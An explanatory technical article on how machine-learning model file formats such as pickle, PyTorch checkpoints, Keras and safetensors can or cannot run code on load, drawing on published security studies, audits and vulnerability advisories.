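# Model file formats as executable code: what each can run and what that means for security

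## What is in a model file, and when is it a program?

A machine-learning model is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training finds good values for them, often at great expense, and the trained model is then saved to a file so that other people can use it without training it again. Writing a model from memory to a file is called serialization. Rebuilding it from the file is called deserialization, and the program that does this is the loader. Many of these files are shared through model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

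Some model files contain only labelled numbers, while others contain instructions that the user's computer will carry out. The developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks (software libraries for building and running models), warn users to assume that a model file contains such instructions. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs", and TensorFlow's policy uses almost the same words.

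### What the file holds and what the loader does

To run, a saved model needs its weights, a description of the calculation that uses them, and some settings. The weights are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 tensor contains about 16.8 million numbers and takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. The same bytes could also fill a 2,048 by 8,192 tensor, so the file has to record each tensor's shape, along with its name and number type. The description of the calculation, usually called the architecture, specifies which operations combine the tensors and in what order. The settings include the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary.

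Not every format stores all of this. Safetensors stores tensors but cannot save the architecture (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, call a format self-contained if a single loading command restores the whole model, and non-self-contained if the user has to supply the model's definition separately.

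Sometimes the installed library already has the missing definition. Models built with XGBoost, a library for decision trees, always have the same kind of structure, so a plain list of values is enough. But a researcher who designs a language model with a new way of encoding word positions has to ship Python code that defines it. Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. If the user switches on a setting named `trust_remote_code`, the loading library downloads a repository's custom code and runs it with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. A user who chooses a weights-only file may therefore still run code from another file.

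According to Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, a loader reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure, restores the weights and returns a model ready for use. Before loading the model, the software has to identify the file type. A name ending in `.bin` may belong to at least three kinds of file, so Ali and Case had their analysis tool inspect the opening bytes to tell them apart.

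### Four kinds of content

The contents of model files fall into four kinds, listed here roughly in order of power.

The numbers in a model file are stored with labels. A typical entry has a name, such as "layer 3, output weights", a shape, a number type and the bytes themselves. The loader copies the bytes into memory. Nothing in the entry determines what the computer does next unless other code uses it that way. TensorFlow's developers give the example of a program that builds a file path from a saved text value, which lets whoever controls the value choose which file the program opens.

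A chat template is a short program, usually written in the Jinja language, that turns a conversation's list of messages into the one continuous text a language model reads. A harmless template goes through the messages in order, writes the speaker's role before each, and skips any that are empty. If the small interpreter that runs the template confines it properly, the template receives the conversation and a few other values and returns only text. Even then, it can contain hidden logic, a rule that changes the model's behaviour under some condition without the user's knowledge.

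**A computation graph limited to fixed operators.** A computation graph writes the model's calculation as operations joined by the data that flows between them. Each kind of operation is an operator. One layer of a simple network is

y = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the input, W and b are tensors from the file, and the operators are matrix multiplication, addition and maximum. A graph built from arithmetic alone turns tensors into other tensors and can do nothing else to the machine. The list of permitted operators therefore matters more than the fact that a list exists. If one operator reads files, the graph can read files. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* accordingly ask for a trusted process that controls which operations an untrusted model can reach.

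**Host code** runs on the user's machine with the loader's privileges and can reach files, the network and other programs. The repository for the language model DeepSeek-R1 contains a harmless example, a Python script that defines a class for the model's settings. When the user allows remote code, the loading library runs this script, and it would run a hostile one in the same way. Host code can also start from inside the weights file. For example, files in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can name Python functions and have them called.

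The order is only rough. A template in a poorly sandboxed interpreter may be able to access more of the system than an arithmetic graph can, and a graph with powerful operators may be as dangerous as host code.

### Load time and inference time

Load time is when the loader reads the file, and inference time is whenever someone later uses the model. Loading a file can harm a user who never uses the model, because host code in a pickle file runs while the loader is rebuilding the model. A graph's operators mostly don't run until there is an input to process, and a chat template runs whenever the software prepares a conversation. Python code shipped with the weights can run at both times, once when the library imports it and again whenever the model calls its functions.

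Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, add training as a further phase, for users who later adjust the model. They also point to attacks that misuse legitimate framework functions during inference, which a check of loading alone would miss. Even a trial run may miss malicious code. Ali and Case note that such code may respond only to particular inputs, which a tester has to guess.

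### A feature or a bug

Loading a model file can run code because the format's designers allowed it or because the loader has a bug. Pickle runs code by design. It rebuilds complicated objects by calling functions, so Python's maintainers have no bug to patch. The manual for Python's *pickle* module warns that a malicious file can execute arbitrary code during loading, and tells readers never to load pickle data from an untrusted source.

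Bugs in the parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file's bytes, are a different risk. For example, a file may declare a tensor of one size but supply data of another. If the parser doesn't check for the mismatch and reject the file, it may read or write outside the memory it has set aside. Writing there corrupts memory, and an attacker who controls the data written can sometimes take over the program.

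PyTorch had a bug of this sort in the restricted loader it offers as protection against pickle. With `weights_only=True`, the loader accepts only tensors and simple values. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that the loader failed to validate some pickle instructions and missed mismatches between declared and actual sizes, so a malformed file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. The database rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2.10.0 fixed the bug and kept the restricted loader. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 30 January 2026. In its policy for version 2.6.0, which contained the bug, PyTorch had called the restricted loader "secure to our knowledge", while conceding that it exposes far more to attack than safetensors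 does.

Both a feature and a bug can let a model file run code on the host, but only the bug can be fixed without removing a feature. The distinction also skews public vulnerability records. TensorFlow's developers do not count harm from untrusted models as a vulnerability, and PyTorch's policy is the same. A format can therefore run arbitrary code by design without this appearing in any vulnerability database, so a short list of known vulnerabilities is poor evidence that a format is safe.

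Some cases fall between the two. Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, saves the architecture as JSON, a plain text format for structured data, and has a "safe mode" that blocks one known way of embedding Python code. Digregorio and colleagues found in 2025 that the JSON could still refer to functions outside Keras, which the loader would import and run. The developers responded with an allowlist of permitted modules and blocked all others. The researchers then got code to run again using functions inside Keras, and the developers tightened the rules further. Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", though Keras's maintainers still patched the next flaw. Each fix further limited what the loader could rebuild from a file, so the problem looks more like a feature being gradually restricted than an ordinary bug.

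### The attacker and the user

The research shares a fairly modest threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker publishes a file on a hub or sends it directly, and a user downloads and loads it with ordinary privileges. The attacker has no earlier access to the user's machine and, in the 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues, no control over the user's settings. The attack succeeds if it runs code with the rights of the process that loaded the model. On a personal computer, that is usually enough to read the owner's documents and stored passwords without administrator rights.

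Siddiq and colleagues write that an attacker can deliver a malicious file by altering a copy of a well-known model and presenting it as an improvement, hijacking a trusted maintainer's account, or tampering with a file in transit. Ali and Case reasonably assume that the attacker also tests the file against public scanners before uploading it.

Users may not expect that loading a model can run code. Digregorio and colleagues showed a PyTorch command that permits unrestricted pickle to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and only 28 raised arbitrary code execution as a concern. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the result as indicative.

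The threat model in Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only harm to the host system and excludes attacks on the model's predictions. A template or graph that quietly changes the model's answers without touching a file or the network would pass their test.

### Why "data" and "code" are not enough

Researchers commonly sort formats into two classes. The 2025 study defines a code-based format as one that serializes the model's code objects directly, as pickle does, and a data-based format as one that describes the model's structure declaratively, as JSON does. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split and classifies safetensors and GGUF, a format common for running language models on personal computers, as data-based. Code-based formats are still in use. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created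 between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads.

The split records how a file encodes a model. What the file can make a computer do is another matter, as the 2025 study's own survey of frameworks shows:

| Format and setting | Class | What the file can cause to run |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, JSON | Data-based | No code of its own; the library supplies the calculation |
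| ONNX | Data-based | A graph of predefined operators, which external libraries can extend |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based | A graph whose operators amount to arbitrary code |
| PyTorch, weights-only | Code-based | Reconstruction of tensors and simple values |
| PyTorch, unrestricted | Code-based | Arbitrary code |

ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and SavedModel both store graphs in the same binary encoding, but their operators can do different things. PyTorch's two settings read the same kind of file and differ only in the loader. Templates are also hard to classify. A GGUF file can carry a chat template, which the parser reads as data but the Jinja interpreter runs as a program.

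According to Python's manual, reading untrusted JSON "does not in itself" make arbitrary code execution possible, but a program can still create that risk through how it uses the data. In Keras, the JSON parser worked correctly, and the vulnerability came from what the loader did with the names it found in the JSON.

Dividing formats simply into safe and unsafe can overstate the risk of some of them. Casey and colleagues marked safetensors as the only safe format of eight and grouped ONNX with pickle. Their ONNX attack stored malicious text in the file's metadata and needed either a tricked user or a separate script to load it. By that standard safetensors would also be unsafe, since it can hold metadata too. Digregorio and colleagues judge arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely because its operators are limited, and their argument is the stronger one about the format itself.

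Three questions are more useful than classifying a model file as data or as a program. The first is what can run, which may be nothing, a template, a graph of certain operators, or any code. The second is whether it runs at load time or at inference time. The third is whether it can reach only the model's own inputs and outputs, or also files, the network and other programs. The answers depend on the format, the loader and the loader's settings.

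Harmless models need very little access to the rest of the machine. Digregorio and colleagues (2026) could list the expected interactions between a framework and the operating system during one phase of use in 4 to 21 entries, and matrix arithmetic makes no requests to the operating system. Users can therefore often limit what a file can access without knowing what is in it. The developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF models, tell users to run every untrusted model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

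## Why does loading a pickle file run code?

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and a program loads the file by carrying them out. Some instructions import and call Python functions, which run like any other code in that program. The format allows this because Python's developers wanted it to save nearly any object, including objects of classes nobody had written yet.

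### The pickle machine

Python includes a small interpreter, called the pickle machine, that executes a pickle file's instructions. No official document specifies it. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes the format as whatever Python's own implementations accept. Two of these implementations run pickle files, one written in Python and a faster one in C. A third only lists a file's instructions.

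The machine keeps its working data in a stack, a metastack and a memo. Most instructions add an item to the top of the stack or take one off. When the machine needs to collect several items before using them together, it moves the current stack to the metastack and starts a new one. The memo stores finished objects by number, so the machine needs to build an object only once even if it occurs twice in a model.

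Pickle is very limited as a programming language. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the pickle machine has no conditionals, loops or arithmetic. It reads the file once from start to finish and returns whatever is on top of the stack at the end.

Most instructions only build numbers, text and lists. Qin and colleagues sort the ones that matter for security into three groups:

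- **Import** instructions fetch a class or function from a Python module and put it on the stack.
- **Invoke** instructions call something on the stack with arguments from the file. Some create an instance of a class, and one restores an object's saved state, which can run a method that the class defines for the purpose.
- **Alter** instructions change an object that already exists, for instance by adding an entry to a dictionary. The object usually belongs to the model, but it can also be an imported one that other parts of the Python program rely on.

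### A harmless file, step by step

PyTorch holds a model's weights in an ordered dictionary, a Python collection of name and value pairs that keeps the pairs in order. The table traces the loading of a file that rebuilds a tiny ordered dictionary with two settings, 12 layers and 8 heads. The file uses version 2 of the pickle format, PyTorch's default. PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source code of the restricted loader, shows what each instruction does to the stack and the memo. In the table, the rightmost item is the top of the stack.

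| Step | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PROTO 2 | Notes the format version | empty |
| 2 | GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Fetches the class | OrderedDict class |
| 3 | BINPUT 0 | Copies the top item to memo slot 0 | OrderedDict class |
| 4 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | OrderedDict class, |
| 5 | REDUCE | Calls the class with those arguments | { } |
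| 6 | BINPUT 1 | Copies the new dictionary to memo slot 1 | { } |
| 7 | MARK | Moves the stack to the metastack | empty |
| 8 | BINUNICODE "layers" | Adds the text | "layers" |
| 9 | BINPUT 2 | Copies the text to memo slot 2 | "layers" |
| 10 | BININT1 12 | Adds the number | "layers", 12 |
| 11 | BINUNICODE "heads" | Adds the text | "layers", 12, "heads" |
| 12 | BINPUT 3 | Copies the text to memo slot 3 | "layers", 12, "heads" |
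| 13 | BININT1 8 | Adds the number | "layers", 12, "heads", 8 |
| 14 | SETITEMS | Brings back the old stack and puts the pairs in the dictionary | {layers: 12, heads: 8} |
| 15 | STOP | Returns the top item | empty |

Even this file makes the loader perform an import (step 2), a call (step 5) and a change to an object (step 14). The loader never reads the memo, because nothing in the dictionary occurs twice.

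### From one class to any function

Step 2 identifies the class by two pieces of text, the name of a module and a name inside that module. The ordinary pickle machine passes both to Python's import system and puts the result on the stack. Step 5 then calls whatever is beneath the arguments on the stack. Neither step checks that the callable (any function or class that Python can call) has anything to do with dictionaries or machine learning. The same two instructions can therefore run any callable on the user's machine, including some in Python's standard library that run operating-system commands or execute text as Python code.

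The pickle machine has no loops or conditionals, but this doesn't make loading safe, because a function it calls can use all of Python. Importing a module can be dangerous even if the pickle never calls anything in it, because Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports the module. For this reason, Trail of Bits treats the import instruction as unsafe by itself.

Harmless pickle files can call functions to rebuild saved objects. A programmer can give a class a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it writes both into the file, and the pickle machine calls the function when the file is loaded. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor class that rebuilds itself by reading weights from a named file, so loading a legitimate pickle file of that kind opens a second file.

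### Formats that wrap pickle

Many model files contain a pickle file inside another format. Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved checkpoints, which usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, as ZIP archives. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the layout. An entry named `data.pkl` holds the pickled object without the numbers in its tensors, a folder named `data` holds those numbers in separate files, and two small entries record the byte order and a version number. For each tensor, `data.pkl` contains a reference to one of the files in `data` and a call to a PyTorch function that rebuilds the tensor from that file. So even loading a checkpoint that contains only weights involves importing and calling functions.

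The number of imports and calls a model needs depends on the library. Kellas and colleagues examined 76 popular models made with sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, and found five different imports and two different calls. In 51 models from the image-recognition library YOLOv11, they found 63 imports and 11 calls.

Joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, stores large arrays efficiently and pickles the rest. Dill extends pickle to objects that pickle cannot save, such as functions defined on the fly, so a dill file may contain a function's code as well as its name. NumPy, the standard Python package for arrays, stores an ordinary numeric array as a short header followed by raw bytes, without using pickle. The elements of an object array can be any Python objects, so NumPy pickles them. It loads such an array only if the user explicitly allows pickle.

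A file's extension is a poor guide to whether loading it requires pickle. Qin and colleagues collected 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them, and the researchers tested those and found that 580 did not need pickle. They tested NumPy files by trying to load each one with pickle switched off.

### Why Python's developers cannot simply fix it

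A safe pickle loader would have to refuse dangerous calls and still make the ones that models need. But Python programmers keep writing new classes, and each class can name its own function for rebuilding its objects. A loader with a fixed list of permitted functions can restore only the objects its developers anticipated, but pickle is meant to handle new classes too.

Functions also don't divide neatly into harmless and dangerous ones. Qin and colleagues report that some YOLO models rebuild their detection parts with a general Python function that fetches any named part of an object. If the loader blocks this function, those models stop working, but if the loader allows it, an attacker could use it too.

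The Python manual suggests signing pickle data to detect tampering. This works between parties who already trust each other. On a public hub, a valid signature from a stranger shows only that the file hasn't changed since the stranger signed it.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

In late 2022 PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` setting, off by default, which makes `torch.load` safer but less general. The setting originally allowed simple values, lists, dictionaries, tensors and little else, according to *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the note that accompanied the change. In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the nightly test builds would turn it on, and version 2.6 made it the default for ordinary users. The default applies only if the calling program does not supply its own pickle module.

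The restricted loader is a separate, smaller pickle interpreter. PyTorch's source code for version 2.6 shows that when a file names a class or function, the loader looks it up in a table of objects prepared in advance instead of importing it. The table contains ordered dictionaries and a few other basic Python types, PyTorch's own number and storage types, and about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors. Any other name stops the loading with an error. Before each call, the loader checks again that the function is in the table. It supports only one of pickle's import instructions, and it restores saved state only for approved types.

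Users can add to the table of approved names, but four modules that give access to the operating system and the Python interpreter always stay blocked. For anything else, users have to judge whether an addition is safe, because a file can call an approved function with any arguments the attacker chooses. PyTorch provides a command that lists the unapproved names in a checkpoint, but it may miss types created only during loading.

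PyTorch's restricted loader accepts a dictionary of plain tensors. It rejects whole models saved as Python objects, and it rejects NumPy arrays and custom kinds of tensor unless the user approves their classes. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, while the loader's error message says to do so only if the file comes from a trusted source.

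Kellas and colleagues studied how often people run into these limits. They tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle, and succeeded with 1,426. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used something outside the default allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Some library maintainers respond by turning the protection off for everyone. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models need classes that PyTorch's allowlist lacks. One flair model for recognising names in English text had more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. The researchers had to read the model's instructions and flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do before trying a model.

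### Two published flaws

Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found two serious flaws in the restricted loader.

CVE-2025-32434 is a PyTorch flaw that let a malicious file run commands on the user's machine even with `weights_only=True`. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates it critical and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected, but gives no cause. Other sources disagree about the cause. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, explain that the setting still accepted TorchScript, another PyTorch model format, and that weaknesses in the TorchScript engine let them run code. Alexander Lent, commenting on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a Fedora Linux bug report, blames an old TAR-based checkpoint format, which PyTorch could load only unsafely and still loaded when the user had asked for safe loading.

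The advisory links to the same code change that Lent names. Fedora's adaptation of that change makes the loader refuse TAR checkpoints under the restricted setting, so the TAR gap was real. There may well have been two gaps. On either account, the attacker bypassed the allowlist by using a file type it did not cover.

Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. Users of earlier versions had no safe way to load an untrusted checkpoint, because the default loader ran any code and the restricted one was broken. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who could not leave version 2.1.2 described copying over ten separate changes and getting a series of errors. Someone replied that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they should not do anyway. This advice is sound, but people who follow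 it have much less need for a restricted loader.

The attack on **CVE-2026-24747**, the memory-corruption bug fixed in version 2.10.0, used instructions that the loader allowed. Besides the unchecked tensor sizes, the GitHub Advisory Database lists a second cause, which is that the instructions for setting dictionary entries also worked on objects that were not dictionaries. In the version 2.6 source code, the instruction for adding to a list first checks that its target is a list, but the one for setting a dictionary entry does not check that its target is a dictionary.

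PyTorch's current documentation makes a weaker claim than the policy that called the loader secure. It says that the setting "narrows the surface of remote code execution attacks", but that memory corruption may still be possible and a file can still crash a program or exhaust its resources. It adds that a file that loads correctly may produce a strange tensor that causes memory errors later, when the user's own code uses it.

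### PickleBall: a policy for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate allowlist for each library, reasoning that the library's source code shows which objects its models should contain. To use PickleBall, the user needs to know which library the model was made with, which is normally listed in the model's documentation.

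PickleBall starts with the library's model class in a queue. It checks whether each queued class has a `__reduce__` method. If the class has one, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that the method returns, and queues the types of that function's arguments. If not, PickleBall permits the file to import the class, and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. For example, a text-tagging model might have a tensor and a table of labels as attributes, so PickleBall would queue the tensor class and the label class. The analysis stops when the queue is empty. It produces a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls.

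A replacement for Python's pickle module then enforces the lists. When a file imports something that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. An error occurs only if something later uses the placeholder. This allows models to load even though some libraries save leftover training details, such as output paths, that aren't needed to run them. Twelve flair models loaded with such details missing.

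Kellas and colleagues tested the system on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files. They took 82 of the malicious files from earlier studies of Hugging Face and made the other two themselves.

| Loader | Malicious files blocked | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, weights-only | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

The weights-only loader accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. Its 37.7% failure rate therefore depends largely on how many models the researchers took from those four libraries, and the 15.4% from popular repositories is a better guide to what users encounter. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models that the weights-only loader rejected, but failed on two speech models that the weights-only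 loader accepted, because they loaded a second pickle file during inference that PickleBall's policy did not cover.

YOLO models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 rejections. The researchers trace these partly to inconsistent naming, where a model refers to a class by a shorter name than the library's source code does. Other models failed because someone had attached a new kind of object after creating the model, or because they used a class that the library now keeps only for compatibility. Better analysis could probably fix some of these cases. But Python lets a program attach anything to an object at any time, so analyzing the source code can't predict every legitimate file.

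PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, which is good evidence that it stops the kinds of attack people have found so far. It is weaker evidence that PickleBall would stop an attacker who knows the policy. For sentence_transformers, the policy permits 1,087 imports and 61 calls, although the models use only five imports and two calls. An attacker might be able to combine permitted calls into something harmful. The researchers know of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only loader, but they leave open whether one is possible. PickleBall also takes some manual work, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the analysis would run properly. Producing a policy took a median of only 14 seconds, and enforcing it added less than 2% to the median loading time.

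### How common pickle remains

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of the popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based models, the most popular of which came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle in about 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, and those repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Applegate and Kellas put the figure two years earlier at 500 million.

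Much of the gap between 9.3% and 44.9% comes from which repositories the researchers counted. Kellas and colleagues included every popular repository of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only new ones. A pickle model published in 2021 stays in the Kellas count for as long as people download it, but never appears in the Qin count. The two percentages suggest that model publishers are moving away from pickle, but they cover different sets of repositories, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of that shift.

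Even on a single consistent measure, pickle's share of repositories could fall while its downloads rose. For example, a hub might have 1,000 popular repositories, 600 of which contain pickle. If it gains 4,000 more over the next two years and 400 of those contain pickle, the share drops from 60% to 20%, but the number of pickle repositories rises from 600 to 1,000. The old ones may be gaining users as well. In the study by Kellas and colleagues, the number of popular repositories on Hugging Face grew even faster than in this example, from 2,296 to 16,661 in about two years.

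The download figures also overstate how often people load pickle files. They count downloads per repository, and many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, so someone who fetches only the safetensors version still adds to the total. Repositories with both formats account for about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads. Those with pickle but no safetensors version account for just over 400 million, which is a safer estimate of downloads by people who had little choice but to use pickle. The download data end in March 2025, so whether the rise has continued is unknown.

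Pickle files sometimes come with weights stored in other formats. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their language models as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions adapted by other people that included a pickle file of training settings.

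## What can run when the weights are in safetensors?

Loading a safetensors file runs no code from the file if the loader works as intended. The format stores labelled numbers and a little text and, unlike pickle, has no instructions for importing or calling anything. Hugging Face released it in September 2022 so that people could share PyTorch weights without pickle. Code can still reach the user's machine from other files in the same repository.

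### The layout of a file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's reference library, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON. The rest of the file holds the tensors' numbers, one tensor after another.

The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and two offsets. The first offset is the position of the tensor's first byte, and the second is the position just past its last byte, both counted from the start of the data rather than the start of the file. Subtracting the first offset from the second gives the tensor's size in bytes.

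Take a file with a single 2-by-2 tensor named "test", made of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes up four bytes, so the data takes up 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header is

`{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

which is 60 characters long. The smallest valid file with this header has 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes. docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, the library's source code, shows that the library's own writer adds spaces until the header's length is a multiple of eight. Here it adds four, and the file grows to 88 bytes:

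| Bytes | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, the length of the padded header | 8 |
| 8–67 | The JSON header | 60 |
| 68–71 | Four spaces | 4 |
| 72–87 | The four numbers, row by row | 16 |

### What the loader checks

A hostile file's header can still describe its contents incorrectly, so the loader has to compare the header with the file. It first reads the header length, N, and rejects the file if N is above 100 million or the file ends before the header does. The size limit prevents an enormous header from tying up the JSON parser. The loader then parses the JSON, requires every tensor to have a known number type, a shape and two offsets, and sorts the tensors by offset.

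Next it checks the arithmetic. Suppose tensor i begins at bᵢ and ends at eᵢ, has dimensions d₁, d₂ and so on, and uses k bits for each number. The loader requires that

b₁ = 0

bᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ for every later tensor

eᵢ − bᵢ = (d₁ × d₂ × …) × k / 8

8 + N + e_last = the size of the file

In the example, 16 − 0 equals 2 × 2 × 32 / 8, and 8 + 64 + 16 equals 88. Adding one byte to the end of the file breaks the last equation, and the loader rejects the file. A gap or an overlap between two tensors breaks the second equation.

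These equations rule out several kinds of attack. Every byte in the data section must belong to a tensor, so nobody can attach a second file after the last one. Tensors can't overlap, so a small file can't reuse the same bytes for many tensors and fill the computer's memory. And because each tensor's declared shape has to match its size, the loader avoids the kind of mismatch that contributed to the 2026 memory-corruption bug in PyTorch's restricted pickle loader.

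The loader also checks each multiplication for overflow, because a product too large for a 64-bit integer can wrap around to a small number. Without the check, a very large shape could appear to match 16 bytes of data.

The documentation says the header must begin with an opening brace, but the source code doesn't enforce this, because the check appears only as a comment. This is probably harmless, since the JSON parser allows only whitespace before the brace.

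### The 2023 audit

Some of these checks exist because of an outside review. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face, the AI research group EleutherAI, and the company Stability AI ordered the review before making safetensors the default format for saved models. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent the week of 20 March 2023 reading the source code, running automatic analysis tools, and writing tests that saved and reloaded random tensors to check whether the data came back unchanged.

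Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) list ten findings, none of high severity, in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. In April they checked Hugging Face's fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved.

| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| The loader accepted extra data after the last tensor | Medium | It now rejects such files |
| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | It now checks for overflow |
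| Few tests used hostile files | Medium | More tests and input checks |
| Requests for part of a tensor could go out of bounds | Low | New bounds checks |
| JSON parsers disagree about repeated names | Low | Clearer documentation |
| Installation could bring in old, vulnerable Python packages | Low | Version limits |
| The tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code | Undetermined | A warning and a confirmation step |
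| Saving could crash on malformed JSON | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
| The loader doesn't check for infinite or undefined numbers | Informational | Documented the behaviour |
| The loader allows tensors with no data | Informational | Kept, because PyTorch produces them |

The extra-data problem allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once, so one program would read it as a safetensors model and another as, say, a Keras model. A company could then inspect one model and run a different one. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that was also a ZIP archive containing four such files.

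If a header lists the same tensor name twice, some JSON parsers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The documentation now forbids repeated names, but Hugging Face adds that "Not all parsers may respect this." Independent loaders already existed in 2023, and a fix to the reference library doesn't protect their users.

The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a binary header and starting each file with a signature and a version number, which would make files harder to mistake for another format. The current layout still uses a JSON header and doesn't start with a signature or version number.

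EleutherAI called safetensors safe in its headline, while the auditors reported "significant flaws" in their own summary. The two descriptions are compatible because the auditors didn't find a safetensors file that could run code by itself, and the flaws in the loader mostly led to crashes or to confusion between formats. The core library is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and the auditors gave it their top rating for memory safety. But they rated its handling of input data as weak, and they warned that a time-limited review can't find everything. The developers have since rewritten the size calculation that the auditors examined, in order to support numbers smaller than one byte.

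### What a valid file can still contain

The header may include an entry named `__metadata__`, which holds pairs of free text, such as a title or the name of a framework. Every value must be text, and the loader only returns it to the program that requests it. The text could do harm only if that program used it carelessly. For example, if a program read the name of a Python class from the metadata, imported it and created an object, the file could choose what code runs, as a pickle file can, even though the safetensors file would be valid. Keras had a similar weakness with names in its JSON files.

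The safetensors loader accepts any bytes of the right length as weights, including infinite and undefined values, which may cause errors in later calculations. The format also provides no way to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that someone has trained to misbehave, since both are stored as tensors.

### Code from the files beside the weights

A safetensors file can't store a model's architecture, so the loading software has to get it from somewhere else. For most language models, it comes from Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, which includes code for many common architectures. Each repository has a configuration file, `config.json`, that specifies the model's architecture and settings such as the number of layers.

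For an architecture that Transformers lacks, the configuration file can point to Python files in the repository. Loading then goes roughly as follows:

1. The library downloads `config.json` and finds that it names a class in one of the repository's Python files.
2. It checks whether the user has allowed this by turning on `trust_remote_code`.
3. If so, it downloads the Python files and imports them, which runs their top-level code.
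4. It uses the classes in those files to build an empty model.
5. It reads the safetensors file and fills the model with weights.

Hostile code in the Python files would run at step 3, before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights doesn't affect whether it runs. The configuration file is also plain data. It only names the code, so a scanner looking for instructions inside it would find none.

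The setting allows either all the custom code in the repository or none of it. Siddiq and colleagues examined five hubs, and none of them fully isolates such code while a model loads.

Their 2026 study counted the repositories with custom code on each hub:

| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
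| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The researchers included a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or a Python file with one of the names that loading software looks for. This test is reasonable, but it may include some models that would load without the extra files. On Hugging Face, almost two thirds of the repositories with custom code were for generating text.

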